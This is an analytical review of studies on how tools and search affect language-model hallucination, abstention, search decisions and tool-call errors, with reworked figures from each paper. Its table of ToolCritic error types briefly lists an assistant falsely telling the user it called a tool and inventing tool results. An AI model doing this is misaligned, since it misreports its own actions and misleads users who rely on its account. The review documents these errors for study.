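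Without tools, the two smallest Qwen models had low hallucination rates. They also stated facts less often, in 52% and 60% of their replies, compared with 79% for Qwen3-235B. This can't fully explain their low rates, because the hallucination rate counts only replies that contain facts. The small models may have mostly repeated what the user had told them, which counts as grounded, while the larger ones volunteered names and places.

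### Do more capable models gain more?

Sui and colleagues conclude that the benefits of tools are "strongly capacity-dependent," with weaker models gaining only marginally. This claim is easiest to check on the open Qwen3 models because their sizes are public. Tools reduced the hallucination rate by 4, 9, 17 and 40 percentage points in the models with 8, 14, 32 and 235 billion parameters, respectively. Size may not fully explain this pattern, because the larger models also started with higher hallucination rates and so had more room to improve. Qwen3-8B could have improved by at most 11.4 points.

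The relative falls were 37%, 43%, 33% and 56%. The largest of the four models still improved the most, but the other three show no trend. Qwen3-Next-80B fits neither pattern, with a fall of 5 points, or 8%. It uses only about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each word it writes, so it is arguably the smallest of the five. The absolute fall matters more to users because it is closer to the number of ungrounded details they are spared, but the relative fall is a fairer test of how well a model uses its tools.

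The results by capability tier don't show a steady rise either. With action-oriented users, the middle tier called tools most often and improved the most, while the strongest models called them sparingly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a middle-tier model, had the largest fall in hallucination. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano had the two highest support scores with tools, but two of the smaller falls in hallucination. More capable models may well use tools better, but these nine results are weak evidence that they do.

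*ComPASS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one model calls the tools and another writes the reply. The models had 12 simulated tools for social support, such as a music recommender and a medical appointment assistant, and another language model rated their replies from one to five. When GPT-5.1 did both jobs, it scored 3.80 for helpfulness, against 2.18 for Qwen3-8B. The score was 3.58 when Qwen3-8B called the tools and GPT-5.1 wrote the reply, but only 2.59 when they swapped roles. Qwen3-8B's lower score therefore came mostly from how it used the tool results, and comparatively little from how it chose and called the tools. The study didn't measure hallucinations.

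### Support quality, and why it isn't independent of the hallucination measure

TEA-Bench's support score averages five ratings by a language model: diversity, fluency, human-likeness, the quality of the recommendations and whether the user took them up. The score rose for eight of the nine models and fell from 76.8 to 76.4 for Qwen3-14B. That fall is too small to mean much, since raising 15 of the model's 810 individual ratings by one step each would have erased it.

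The average combines different results for the two kinds of user. Every model's support score rose with action-oriented users, but five of the nine scores fell with emotion-oriented users, including Qwen3-14B's, from 73.5 to 70.7. Sui and colleagues suggest that weaker models overdo tool-related recommendations when the user wants sympathy. The strongest models hardly called any tools in these conversations.

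Tools also improved factual grounding more for action-oriented users than for emotion-oriented ones. Access to tools cut Qwen3-235B's hallucination rate from 70.6% to 12.7% with action-oriented users, but only from 71.9% to 50.2% with emotion-oriented users.

The support score and the hallucination measure are connected by design. When the checking model flags a detail, the simulated user is told to react to it with doubt or confusion in the next turn. The rating model is told to mark a conversation down if the user questions or resists what the supporter says. An ungrounded statement therefore lowers the support score even if it is true. The three models whose hallucination rates fell most also had the largest gains in support, as expected from this design.

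Huang and colleagues provide some separate evidence, because their main test rates a single reply and has no doubting user. GPT-5.1 scored 3.80 for helpfulness with tools and 3.46 when it wrote a purely empathetic reply without them. Its empathy score was 4.15 in both cases. So tools probably make supportive replies more helpful, at least as rated by a language model.

Real people might react differently from simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative and pushed back less often when a conversation went wrong, and models acting as raters often gave higher ratings than people did. These findings may not carry over to TEA-Bench, because the tasks weren't emotional support and TEA-Bench's simulated users are instructed to hesitate and argue.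 TEA-Bench's overall support score also matched human ratings fairly well in a check on 150 conversations (a correlation of about 0.75). But the human raters read conversations with simulated users, so their ratings can't show whether a distressed person would have taken the advice.

### True facts that count as hallucinations

TEA-Bench's main weakness as a test of factual accuracy is that it never checks whether a statement is true. If a user says they are in Chicago and need some air, a model without tools might suggest Millennium Park, based on its training. The park exists, but the reply counts as hallucinated because the park appears in neither the user's messages nor a tool result. If the model had first found the park with the map tool, the same reply would count as grounded.

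This rule makes sense for judging whether a model sticks to its sources, but it biases comparisons of models with and without tools, because tools add to the list of permitted sources and knowledge from training is never on it. Larger models know more true things that they might volunteer, so the rule could also exaggerate their hallucination rates without tools. That would also exaggerate the apparent effect of capability.

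Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much of the content in summaries that didn't come from the source text was still true. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how often language models flag correct short answers as errors. They had people label 900 answers for factual correctness, then asked seven models to flag anything that a short reference answer didn't support. GPT-5-mini flagged 255 of the 499 answers that the human annotator considered correct. When the researchers changed the instructions so that information missing from the reference counted as an error only if it was false, it flagged 58. In a further experiment, removing extra details from the answers cut the share of correct ones that were wrongly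 flagged from 52.9% to 23.2%.

In principle, this could account for all of TEA-Bench's benefit, since the published rates put no lower limit on how many flagged replies were false. In the worst case for tools, every flagged reply with tools contained a false claim, while some flagged replies without tools contained only true ones. Gemini had 55 flagged replies per 100 without tools and 17 with them, so in that case the benefit would disappear only if at least 68% of the 55 contained only true claims. For GPT-4o-mini, which went from 22 to 15, the threshold would be 32%.

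In the results of Valjakka and colleagues, between 19% and 49% of the answers flagged under the strict instructions were in fact correct, depending on which model did the flagging. If the lower figure applied to TEA-Bench, tools would still reduce false replies for eight of the nine models, even in this worst case. At the higher figure, only Gemini and Qwen3-235B would clearly benefit. (The two tests are quite different, so this range is only a rough guide.)

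Some of the benefit is surely real. A model without tools can't know the user's local weather, and it can't know which café is nearby unless the user says where they are, so a specific claim about either is a guess. The benefit is less certain for songs, books and landmarks.

The instructions may also have inflated the number of guesses. Sui and colleagues report using the same instructions in all their experiments, telling the model to find parks near the user, check the weather and talk like someone who "quietly looks things up in the background." If the models without tools also received these instructions, they could follow them only by pretending to look things up. Ordinary chatbots without tools aren't encouraged to do this. Consistent with this explanation, the strongest models almost never called a tool with emotion-oriented users, yet their hallucination rates fell slightly when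 tools were available. Tool results can't explain much of these drops, which are small enough to be due to chance.

Human annotators reviewed 150 replies to test the benchmark's checking model. The annotators agreed with 89% of the model's hallucination flags, and the model found 76% of the hallucinations they identified. But the annotators followed the same grounding rule as the model, so their agreement shows only that the model applied the rule fairly well. It doesn't show whether the flagged statements were false.

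A better test would label each detail as grounded, ungrounded but true, or false. TEA-Bench already has most of what this requires, because a checker could use its map and weather tools to verify what the models said without them. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) checks places this way, matching those that models name against a database of real locations. It also repeats the comparison with Yelp listings added, which helps because any one database may be missing a real café.

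Removing the advice about looking things up from the model's instructions when it has no tools would also help isolate the cause. So would adding a condition in which the model has no tools but its instructions include the user's time and location. If most of the benefit appeared there too, it would come from knowing the user's situation, and the maps and news searches would matter less.

### Training small models on good examples

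Sui and colleagues also tried to teach small models to use the tools better. They collected 365 conversations with support scores above 80 and no detected hallucinations, then fine-tuned (trained further) Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on those from the first 60 scenarios. Fine-tuning did not use the other 21 scenarios. All the models in the next table had tools.

| Hallucination rate | Before fine-tuning, all 81 scenarios | After, all 81 | After, the 60 seen in training | After, the 21 unseen |
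|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.2% | 9.7% | 4.6% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.5% | 12.2% | 9.9% | 18.9% |

Both models hallucinated much more on the unseen scenarios than on the seen ones. After fine-tuning, they also stated facts more often overall, with Qwen3-8B doing so in 69% of its replies, up from 52%. Perhaps the examples taught it to mention specific places and events but not to look them up reliably in unfamiliar situations.

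Sui and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may increase hallucination on unfamiliar scenarios. But they report scores from before fine-tuning only for all 81 scenarios together, not separately for the 21 unseen ones. Those 21 may have been harder, in which case the original models would have done worse on them too.

The hallucination ratio allows a partial check, since it averages over every conversation. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B's ratio was 5.41% across all 81 scenarios. Afterwards, it was 3.73% on the 60 scenarios seen in training and 15.8% on the 21 unseen ones. If fine-tuning didn't make the model worse on the seen scenarios, its ratio on them was at least 3.73% beforehand, so its ratio on the unseen ones was at most (81 × 5.41 − 60 × 3.73) / 21, or about 10.2%. The ratio on unseen scenarios would then have risen by at least 5.6 percentage points. For Qwen3-14B, the same calculation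 gives a rise of at least 2.1 points.

So fine-tuning probably did make Qwen3-8B less reliable on unseen scenarios, though by much less than the gap between 4.6% and 24.4%. The evidence is weaker for Qwen3-14B, because each result on the unseen scenarios comes from only 42 conversations and a rise of 2 points could easily be chance.

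## Deciding whether to search, and the loss of "I don't know"

A model that can choose when to search can do so needlessly, which takes time and money and may add a misleading page to its input. It can also answer from training when it should have looked something up.

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, found both errors. They had seven models describe 500 entities from real ChatGPT conversations. Each model did this without search, with a compulsory search, and with the choice of whether to search. Another language model checked the claims in each description and gave it a factuality score from 0 to 1. The table shows four of the models. The last column takes the better of the first two scores for each entity, so it represents perfect decisions in hindsight.

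| Model | No search | Always search | Model decides (share searched) | Best choice in hindsight (share searched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

Mistral never searched, although searching every time would have raised its score by 0.13. Llama always searched, although this improved its description for only 57% of the entities. Search improved GPT-5.5's descriptions of some entities and worsened others, so its average gain was close to zero. The hindsight scores probably exaggerate what better decisions about searching could achieve. GPT-5.5's descriptions vary from one attempt to the next, so the better of two would score higher than the average even if search made no difference.

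### Questions that no search can answer

The harm from a needless search is easiest to see when a question has no answer, because a search will usually return something that resembles one. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested this at Apple and Duke University with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable ones come in three kinds:

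- **Unknown answer:** "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"
- **False premise:** "How many eggs do tigers lay?"
- **Missing context:** "What is the capital of Georgia?" (This could mean the country or the US state.)

The answerable half of the questions, such as how many cubs a tiger gives birth to, is similar to the unanswerable half in topic and length. Nine models answered all the questions without search and then with it, using an August 2025 copy of Wikipedia and up to 10 searches per question. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the models answered the answerable questions correctly and abstained on the unanswerable ones.

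In one example, a user asked for the latest coordinates of the lost city of Atlantis. Without search, Kimi-K2 replied that there are none, because nobody has shown that the city existed. After one search, it gave the coordinates of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania. In another example, a user asked "who was playing when the shooting started." Without search, Llama 3.2 3B asked which shooting the user meant. With search, it named the band on stage during a 2004 nightclub shooting in Ohio.

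On average, search raised answer accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, from 55.5% to 68.8%, and lowered abstention accuracy by 7.0 points, from 54.7% to 47.7%. Xie and colleagues describe these changes as a 24.0% boost and a 12.8% decline, which are relative to the accuracy without search.

### How many unanswerable questions it takes for search to stop paying

Whether search helps overall depends on how many of the questions are unanswerable. If their share is *p*, search changes the overall share of correct responses by 13.3(1 − *p*) − 7.0*p* points. This is zero when *p* is 13.3 / (13.3 + 7.0), or about 66%, so search helps on average unless roughly two-thirds or more of the questions have no answer. The last column of this table shows the same calculation for each model.

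| Model | Answer accuracy, without → with search | Abstention accuracy, without → with search | Search stops paying above this unanswerable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.5% → 71.7% | 53.5% → 47.6% | 71% |
| o4-mini | 62.5% → 73.2% | 52.3% → 49.2% | 78% |
| Kimi-K2 | 62.2% → 72.5% | 50.0% → 50.5% | Always pays |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 60.7% → 72.1% | 52.8% → 52.5% | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 62.2% → 72.8% | 53.3% → 51.2% | 83% |
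| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% → 71.3% | 52.0% → 48.5% | 77% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 56.1% → 67.5% | 54.1% → 53.2% | 93% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.3% → 64.2% | 53.5% → 49.1% | 83% |
| Hermes3-3B | 35.0% → 54.2% | 60.8% → 27.5% | 37% |

(The nine abstention scores without search actually average 53.6%, not the published 54.7%. With that figure, the average break-even point is about 69%.)

Hermes3-3B accounts for most of the average loss. Its abstention accuracy fell by 33.3 points, while the other eight models lost only 2.5 points on average. At that smaller loss, their break-even point is about 84%. Hermes3-3B's small size can't be the whole reason, since Llama 3.2 3B is about as big and lost 4.4 points. The effect on the other eight models is probably real but small, because seven of them got worse, though with 594 unanswerable questions most of the individual losses are small enough to be chance.

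With search, the eight models abstained about 4 percentage points less often on questions with false premises or missing context, but no less often on questions with unknown answers. Abstention on questions with missing context was already low without search, at 27%, and fell to 23% with it.

The break-even calculation treats a made-up answer to an unanswerable question as no worse than a missed right answer. If the made-up answer is three times as bad, the average break-even point drops from 66% to 39%. The share of unanswerable questions in real use is also unclear, because Xie and colleagues took their unanswerable questions from existing tests and chose to make them half of the total.

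Some of the failures to abstain are debatable, too. One question asks where the star of Bethlehem is, and the expected response is that nobody knows. With search, GPT-4o-mini described the silver star in Bethlehem's Church of the Nativity, which may be what a tourist wanted. The judge's instructions also have a section just for search, which doesn't count a response as an abstention if it expresses doubt but keeps trying to answer. This could make the judge stricter with the models that searched. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 84 of 100 abstention verdicts.

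### What extra searching costs

Xie and colleagues define over-searching as continuing to search after it has stopped improving the result. They measure it in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per correct answer. Each question has a weighted token total of *g* + 0.25*x* + 500*s*, where *g* is the number of tokens the model writes, *x* is the number it reads and *s* is the number of searches. The score is the sum of these totals divided by the number of correct responses, including correct abstentions. For example, if the model writes 200 tokens, reads 1,200 and searches once, the total is 200 + 300 + 500 = 1,000. If it gets half of such questions right, the score is 2,000 tokens per correct answer.

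The figure of 500 tokens per search looks like an arithmetic slip. The paper bases it on prices of $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million output tokens, but at those prices one search costs as much as about 8,300 tokens. The measure therefore understates the cost of models that search often.

Even so, search doubled the average from 382 to 765 tokens per correct answer. In a separate test with o4-mini and OpenAI's own search tool, Xie and colleagues raised the maximum number of search turns from 0 to 19:

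| Maximum search turns | Average of answer and abstention accuracy | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 9 | 60.8% | 7,490 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the first few searches. Abstention accuracy alone fell from 52.3% to 46.3% over the whole range.

They also took questions that the models had answered correctly and removed the later searches to see how few would have been enough. The models had averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough. That is 70% more than necessary, but only about one unnecessary search for every four questions.

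### What makes over-searching worse

Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled the number of tokens it used per correct answer, from 517 to 1,492. Its abstention accuracy fell from 46.6% to 45.4%, a difference of about seven questions out of 594, which could easily be chance. These results provide little evidence that more reasoning makes the model less willing to abstain.

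Six models searched four collections. They spent 3.6 times as much per correct answer with a general web collection that excluded Wikipedia as with up-to-date Wikipedia, apparently because they kept searching when the results were poor. Their abstention accuracy was about 50% with both. It was lowest with live web search, at 46.5%, perhaps because someone on the web has proposed an answer to almost any question.

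**Few documents say that something is unknown.** Encyclopedia writers have little reason to list questions that nobody can answer. Only 13–22% of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any sign that the question was unanswerable, according to GPT-4o-mini's classification. The models abstained 89–99% of the time when all the retrieved documents gave such a sign, but only 16–20% when none did.

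This comparison doesn't prove that the documents caused the difference. A question that sources describe as unsolved is probably also easier to recognize as unanswerable. Xie and colleagues tested the cause more directly by adding 10 artificial documents per question to the collection, each explaining why the information is unavailable. Average abstention accuracy rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. They suggest that the added documents may have ranked too low in the search results, or that ordinary documents may have outnumbered them.

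**Earlier turns.** Xie and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini on the same final question after different conversations of up to nine turns. The model's abstention accuracy held steady or rose slightly when all the earlier questions were unanswerable. It fell when they were a mixture, and fell most when they were all answerable. Unlike the factual errors that can build up over a conversation, this drop can happen even if every earlier answer is right.

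They describe this as a snowball effect, in which the model carries its search habits forward. But the model may be imitating its earlier replies, which it could also do without a search tool. The rising cost isn't clear evidence of extra searching either, because every turn adds text that the model has to reread.

### Failing to search

Abstaining is correct only if the model can't find the answer. A model with a search tool can abstain or guess when a quick search would have answered the question.

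*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested models on 200 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and 200 about news published on November 17 and 18, 2025, after the models' training had ended. Every question had "not enough information" as an option. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast chose well when to search, doing so on 1% of the general-knowledge questions and at least 90% of the news questions. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of the news questions (20%), although it got 38 of those right. Without searching, it chose "not enough information" on 90 news questions, answered 42 correctly and got 20 wrong.

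Whether the models searched depended partly on the question's wording. GPT-5 mini searched for 98% of news questions that contained a time cue, such as "recent" or a year, and 82% of those that didn't. Without a time cue, Grok's rate fell from 99% to 77% and Mistral's from 34% to 2%. A user who asks about last week's news without mentioning when it happened is therefore more likely to get an answer from the model's training data.

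The comparison between products isn't quite fair. Mistral and Grok had an instruction to search only for current information or for obscure facts they didn't know, but a flaw in the test software kept it from GPT-5 mini. (The study also included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it didn't record their searches reliably.)

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models search for the questions they can't answer on their own. They asked four small models 817 factual questions, 10 times each, without tools. They counted a question as needing a search for a given model if that model got it wrong even once. When given a search tool, the models used it on only 26–43% of the questions that needed it and on 17–34% of those that didn't, so whether a model searched was only weakly related to whether it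 needed to.

Cheng and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether it needed a tool. In the two models whose errors they traced, the classifier was usually right about the need and the model failed to act accordingly. They call this a gap between knowing and doing, which may be too strong, since the classifier learned from labeled examples and a model can contain information without using it. Still, forcing the models to follow the classifier on new questions cut the share of wrong decisions from 30.5% to 19.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 28.7% to 15.9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

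Better decisions about when to search don't necessarily lead to much better answers. Wu and colleagues built a similar classifier for six models and measured factuality on their 500 entities. It raised Mistral's score from 0.70 to 0.79 and GPT-OSS-120B's from 0.72 to 0.76, but changed the other four models' scores by only 0.01. It never scored higher than searching every time, but for most of the models it matched or nearly matched that policy with 11–32% fewer searches.

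For very small models, searching every time may be better. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, found that small Qwen3 models searched less often than large ones, although the small models know less. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on examples from a 32-billion-parameter model, keeping only those in which the larger model looked up its facts instead of recalling them. On HotpotQA, a test whose questions require combining facts from several articles, the small model trained this way scored 57.6 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 47.9 after training on ordinary examples and 60.3 for the large model.

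Liu and colleagues next took the 5% of search queries that the models were most confident about and made the models answer them from training instead. The large model lost 0.3 points, and two versions of the small model lost 4.8 and 9.0. But these small models had just learned to avoid answering from training, so the test may exaggerate how badly a small model judges its own knowledge.

### Instructions that bring back abstention

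The easiest remedy is to tell the model that it may abstain. Xie and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. In the first, they told the model that the question might be unanswerable, and that if so it should briefly explain why and reply "I don't know." In the second, they added five worked examples, and in the third, they had the model first classify the question as answerable or not. The table also includes the artificial documents. All scores are averages for six models with search.

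| Remedy | Answer accuracy | Abstention accuracy | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Instruction | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Instruction and examples | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Classify first | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Added documents | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

All three prompting methods raised abstention accuracy by at least 10 points, several times what most of the models had lost by searching. Without search or any special instruction, the same six models averaged 59.8% for answers and 52.5% for abstentions, so search with a suitable prompt did better on both. (The models without search would probably also have abstained more if they had received the prompt.)

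The prompting methods lower answer accuracy by an average of 1.5 to 1.8 points. By the same break-even calculation as before, each method's benefit outweighs this loss once about 12 or 13% of the questions are unanswerable. Some losses are larger than the average. For example, the instruction alone lowered Llama 3.3 70B's answer accuracy by 5.5 points. The examples may also help less in real use than they did here, because they resemble the test questions; one asks who will be president of the United States in 2050.

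### Training models to search less

Developers often train search models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If the reward depends only on a correct answer, extra searches don't lower it. *Acting Less is Reasoning More ! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lowers the reward for a correct answer with each extra tool call. In one version, a correct answer after *m* calls earns cos(π*m* / (2*m* + 4)), where 4 is the maximum number of calls. The reward is 1 with no calls, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.5 with four. A wrong answer earns nothing, so the model gains nothing by skipping a search it needs to answer correctly.

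On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, a 7-billion-parameter model trained without the penalty made 3.28 searches per question. With the penalty it made 1.04, and its accuracy barely changed (44.9% and 44.6%). A 3-billion-parameter model lost accuracy, from 40.3% to 35.5%, as its searches fell from 1.74 to 1.01. In a second version, the reward depends on the fewest calls that led to a correct answer to the same question. With this version, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 40.4% to 44.4%, again with fewer searches. Wang and colleagues also changed the model's instructions to say it should call tools only when necessary, so the reward may not explain all of these results.

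*AdaTIR* (2026), which presents a later method that adjusts the penalty to the difficulty of the problem, is more critical of the earlier penalty. It reports that the penalty lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by up to 14.2%. This matches a fall from 23.3% to 20.0% in the original results on a 30-problem competition, where the model solved six problems instead of seven.

More generally, a penalty may teach a model to avoid tools altogether. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that this can happen if the penalty is strong early in training, before the model has learned when tools help. *CARE-PO* (2026) cites work that rewards calls individually so that models don't cut useful calls along with useless ones. *Act Wisely* (Yan, 2026) describes Metis, a model for images and text that first learns to solve the tasks and then learns to limit its calls. Metis made far fewer calls and was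 also more accurate.

A model that searches less doesn't necessarily say "I don't know" more often, though. Wang and colleagues give zero reward for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a model that can't find the answer isn't penalized for guessing. Their tests measure correct answers and numbers of calls, so they don't show whether the model got better at recognizing questions that have no answer. Deducting points for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues recommend for tests, would encourage the model to learn to recognize them.

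## Errors and losses in making the tool call

A model that decides to use a tool still has to write the call correctly. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) explains that the model has to pick a suitable tool and fill in its inputs, called arguments, in a fixed format. A call to find a bus, for example, might need a departure city, a destination, a date and a number of travelers, each under its own label. Once the result arrives, the model has to resume its reasoning.

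Making a tool call gives a model new ways to get a fact wrong, and some tests suggest that it also lowers accuracy on questions the model could have answered from its training alone.

### Eight errors in conversation

Hamad, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ToolCritic*, sort the errors that assistants make with tools in conversation into eight types:

| Error | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Calling too early | Calls a tool before the user has given all the necessary information |
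| Wrong tool | Searches for flights, say, when the user asked for a bus |
| Wrong required argument | Fills in a necessary input incorrectly |
| Wrong optional argument | Omits, adds or misstates an input that the tool can do without |
| False confirmation | Tells the user that it has called a tool when it hasn't |
| Hesitation | Has everything it needs but delays the call |
| Made-up result | Invents information that it should have got from a tool |
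| Misread result | Makes a call and then contradicts what came back |

In one example of calling a tool too early, a user wants to go from Vancouver to Seattle but hasn't said when. The assistant makes up a date, March 15, searches for buses that day, and offers one at 7:30 a.m. for $32. The time and fare both come from the tool, so a checker that compares the reply with the tool's output would count the reply as grounded, even though it would be useless to a user leaving on March 12.

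Hamad and colleagues trained a small model, also called ToolCritic, to catch these errors. It checks each reply before the user sees it and explains any error it finds to the assistant, which can then revise the reply once. The table shows the share of test conversations in which the assistant made every necessary call correctly and took no unnecessary action, such as an extra booking.

| Assistant | No correction | Assistant reviews its own reply | ToolCritic names the type of error | ToolCritic explains the error |
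|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 14.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 27.9% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 7.4% | 6.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.5% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 10.2% |

Claude's success rate nearly doubled, and more than half of the gain depended on a specific explanation. The Llama figures are close to meaningless because they average two runs, and the published spread implies that one run scored zero in every column. The low success rates make the models seem more error-prone than they are, because one wrong argument in a tool call fails a whole conversation. ToolCritic found no error in 77% of Claude's turns, and the most common error it did find was calling a tool too early.

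ToolCritic was trained and tested on the same tools, so it might help less with unfamiliar ones. The success rate also measures whether the calls were right, and doesn't directly measure how many false statements reached the user.

### Tools that don't exist

A model can also call a tool that it doesn't have. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) lists this error, which isn't one of ToolCritic's eight types. How often it happens depends heavily on the software around the model. In *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, Iyer (2026) gave ten models prompts written to induce errors. The models invented a tool 3 times when the interface enforced the list of tools and 34 times when a program extracted the calls from ordinary text.

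In small models, the accuracy of a tool call also depends on how long the model reasons before making it. *Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 tasks, each with two to four functions to choose from, and varied the number of tokens the model could use to reason before the call.

| Reasoning before the call | Correct | Invented function | Wrong function | Wrong arguments | No readable call |
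|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 3.0% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 3.0% |
| 32 tokens | 64.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| 256 tokens | 25.0% | 18.0% | 28.0% | 27.5% | 1.5% |

A sentence or so of reasoning was enough for the model to choose the right function. When it reasoned for longer, it lost track of the task, and in one weather task it called "photosynthesis.process." The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also rose and then fell as its reasoning got longer. Phi-3-mini, from a different family, also did best with 32 tokens of reasoning but never fell below its accuracy without reasoning, so the collapse may be specific to these Qwen models. Qi then made the model write the function's name first. This eliminated invented functions, but accuracy stayed at 64.0% because the model still got arguments wrong.

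Healy and colleagues tried to detect bad tool calls from a model's internal activity before the calls ran. Their detector correctly classified 73–86% of calls from three open models. Accuracy was higher, at 94–95%, when the same model was asked three times and the calls were checked for agreement, but this took three times as much computation.

### The tool-use tax

Even when its calls are valid, a model may do worse with a tool than without one. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss the tool-use tax. The researchers tested three models on 500 arithmetic word problems from the standard GSM8K set. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model must find the total. Each problem came in its original form and in four versions with distracting sentences, such as one about another person who sold clips. The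 models also answered 357 HotpotQA questions, which draw on several articles, in the same five forms.

To find out where the loss arises, Zhang and colleagues compared four conditions, each of which adds one element to the last:

1. The model reasons step by step, with no tool.
2. It answers in the format used for tool calls, still with no tool.
3. It can call a tool, but the tool returns a placeholder with no useful content.
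4. It can call a working tool.

The change from the first condition to the second is the format cost. The change from the second to the third is the procedure cost, and the change from the third to the fourth is the gain from the tool. Qwen3-4B got 85.44% of the arithmetic problems right with plain reasoning, 84.84% in tool-call format, 30.64% with the useless calculator and 52.08% with the working one. In percentage points, the decomposition is therefore:

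−0.60 − 54.20 + 21.44 = −33.36

Here are the results for all three models:

| Test and model | Plain reasoning | Format cost | Procedure cost | Gain from tool | Working tool | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen3-4B | 85.44% | −0.60 | −54.20 | +21.44 | 52.08% | −33.36 |
| Arithmetic, Qwen3-32B | 91.40% | −12.84 | −27.64 | +24.84 | 75.76% | −15.64 |
| Arithmetic, GPT-4.1-mini | 90.72% | −3.96 | −37.92 | +27.76 | 76.60% | −14.12 |
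| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 74.79% | −3.87 | −14.23 | +15.63 | 72.32% | −2.47 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 84.15% | −0.17 | −1.91 | +0.96 | 83.03% | −1.12 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 87.06% | −1.40 | −0.78 | +1.57 | 86.44% | −0.62 |

The distracting sentences didn't cause this loss, though Zhang and colleagues present it as a loss under distraction. On the original arithmetic problems, the three models lost 39.8, 16.4 and 17.8 points, more than their average losses over all five versions.

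The paper's explanation is that the calculator mostly supplied an ability the models already had. Qwen3-4B solved 673 problem versions with the working calculator that it had failed with the useless one, but it had already solved 603 of those by plain reasoning. That leaves 70 out of 2,500 that it solved only with the working calculator.

### What the procedure cost really measures

The 54-point loss attributed to the tool-calling procedure is probably not due to the procedure alone, because the useless tool probably also misleads the model. The printed instructions tell the tool-using model to call the calculator for all arithmetic and not to compute "in your head." If the calculator then returns a placeholder, a model that follows them has no permitted way to reach the answer.

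If *x* of the 54.20 points come from being misled, a working calculator removes that loss, so the gain from the tool is overstated by *x* too. The true loss from the procedure is then 54.20 − *x* and the true gain from the tool is 21.44 − *x*, while the net loss is still 33.36. The four conditions can't determine *x*, but the difference between the second and fourth gives the combined effect of the procedure and a working calculator. This is a loss of 32.8 points for Qwen3-4B, 10.2 for GPT-4.1-mini and 2.8 for Qwen3-32B. Most of Qwen3-32B's net loss therefore came from the format, although the published decomposition attributes a larger loss to the procedure.

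The instructions favor plain reasoning in another way. They tell the model to write out its steps before answering when it has no tool, but to answer first and explain briefly afterwards when it has the calculator. Much of models' ability to solve such problems comes from working step by step, so these particular instructions may account for some of the accuracy lost with the calculator.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B with a calculator that returned the correct final answer whatever the model sent it. The model scored 89.2%, higher than with plain reasoning. Although being given the answer makes the task far easier, the result shows that the model could usually make a call, wait and resume without losing track, so its main difficulty was working out what to send the calculator. In 58% of its failures with the ordinary calculator, it had made too few successful calculations to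 finish the problem.

### Why the question set lost so little

On HotpotQA, the models lost only 0.6 to 2.5 points. The passages were already in the prompt in all four conditions, and the tools for searching and reading sentences apparently covered the same passages, so a model had the information it needed without using the search tool. This would explain why the scores of Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini barely changed when the tools stopped working.

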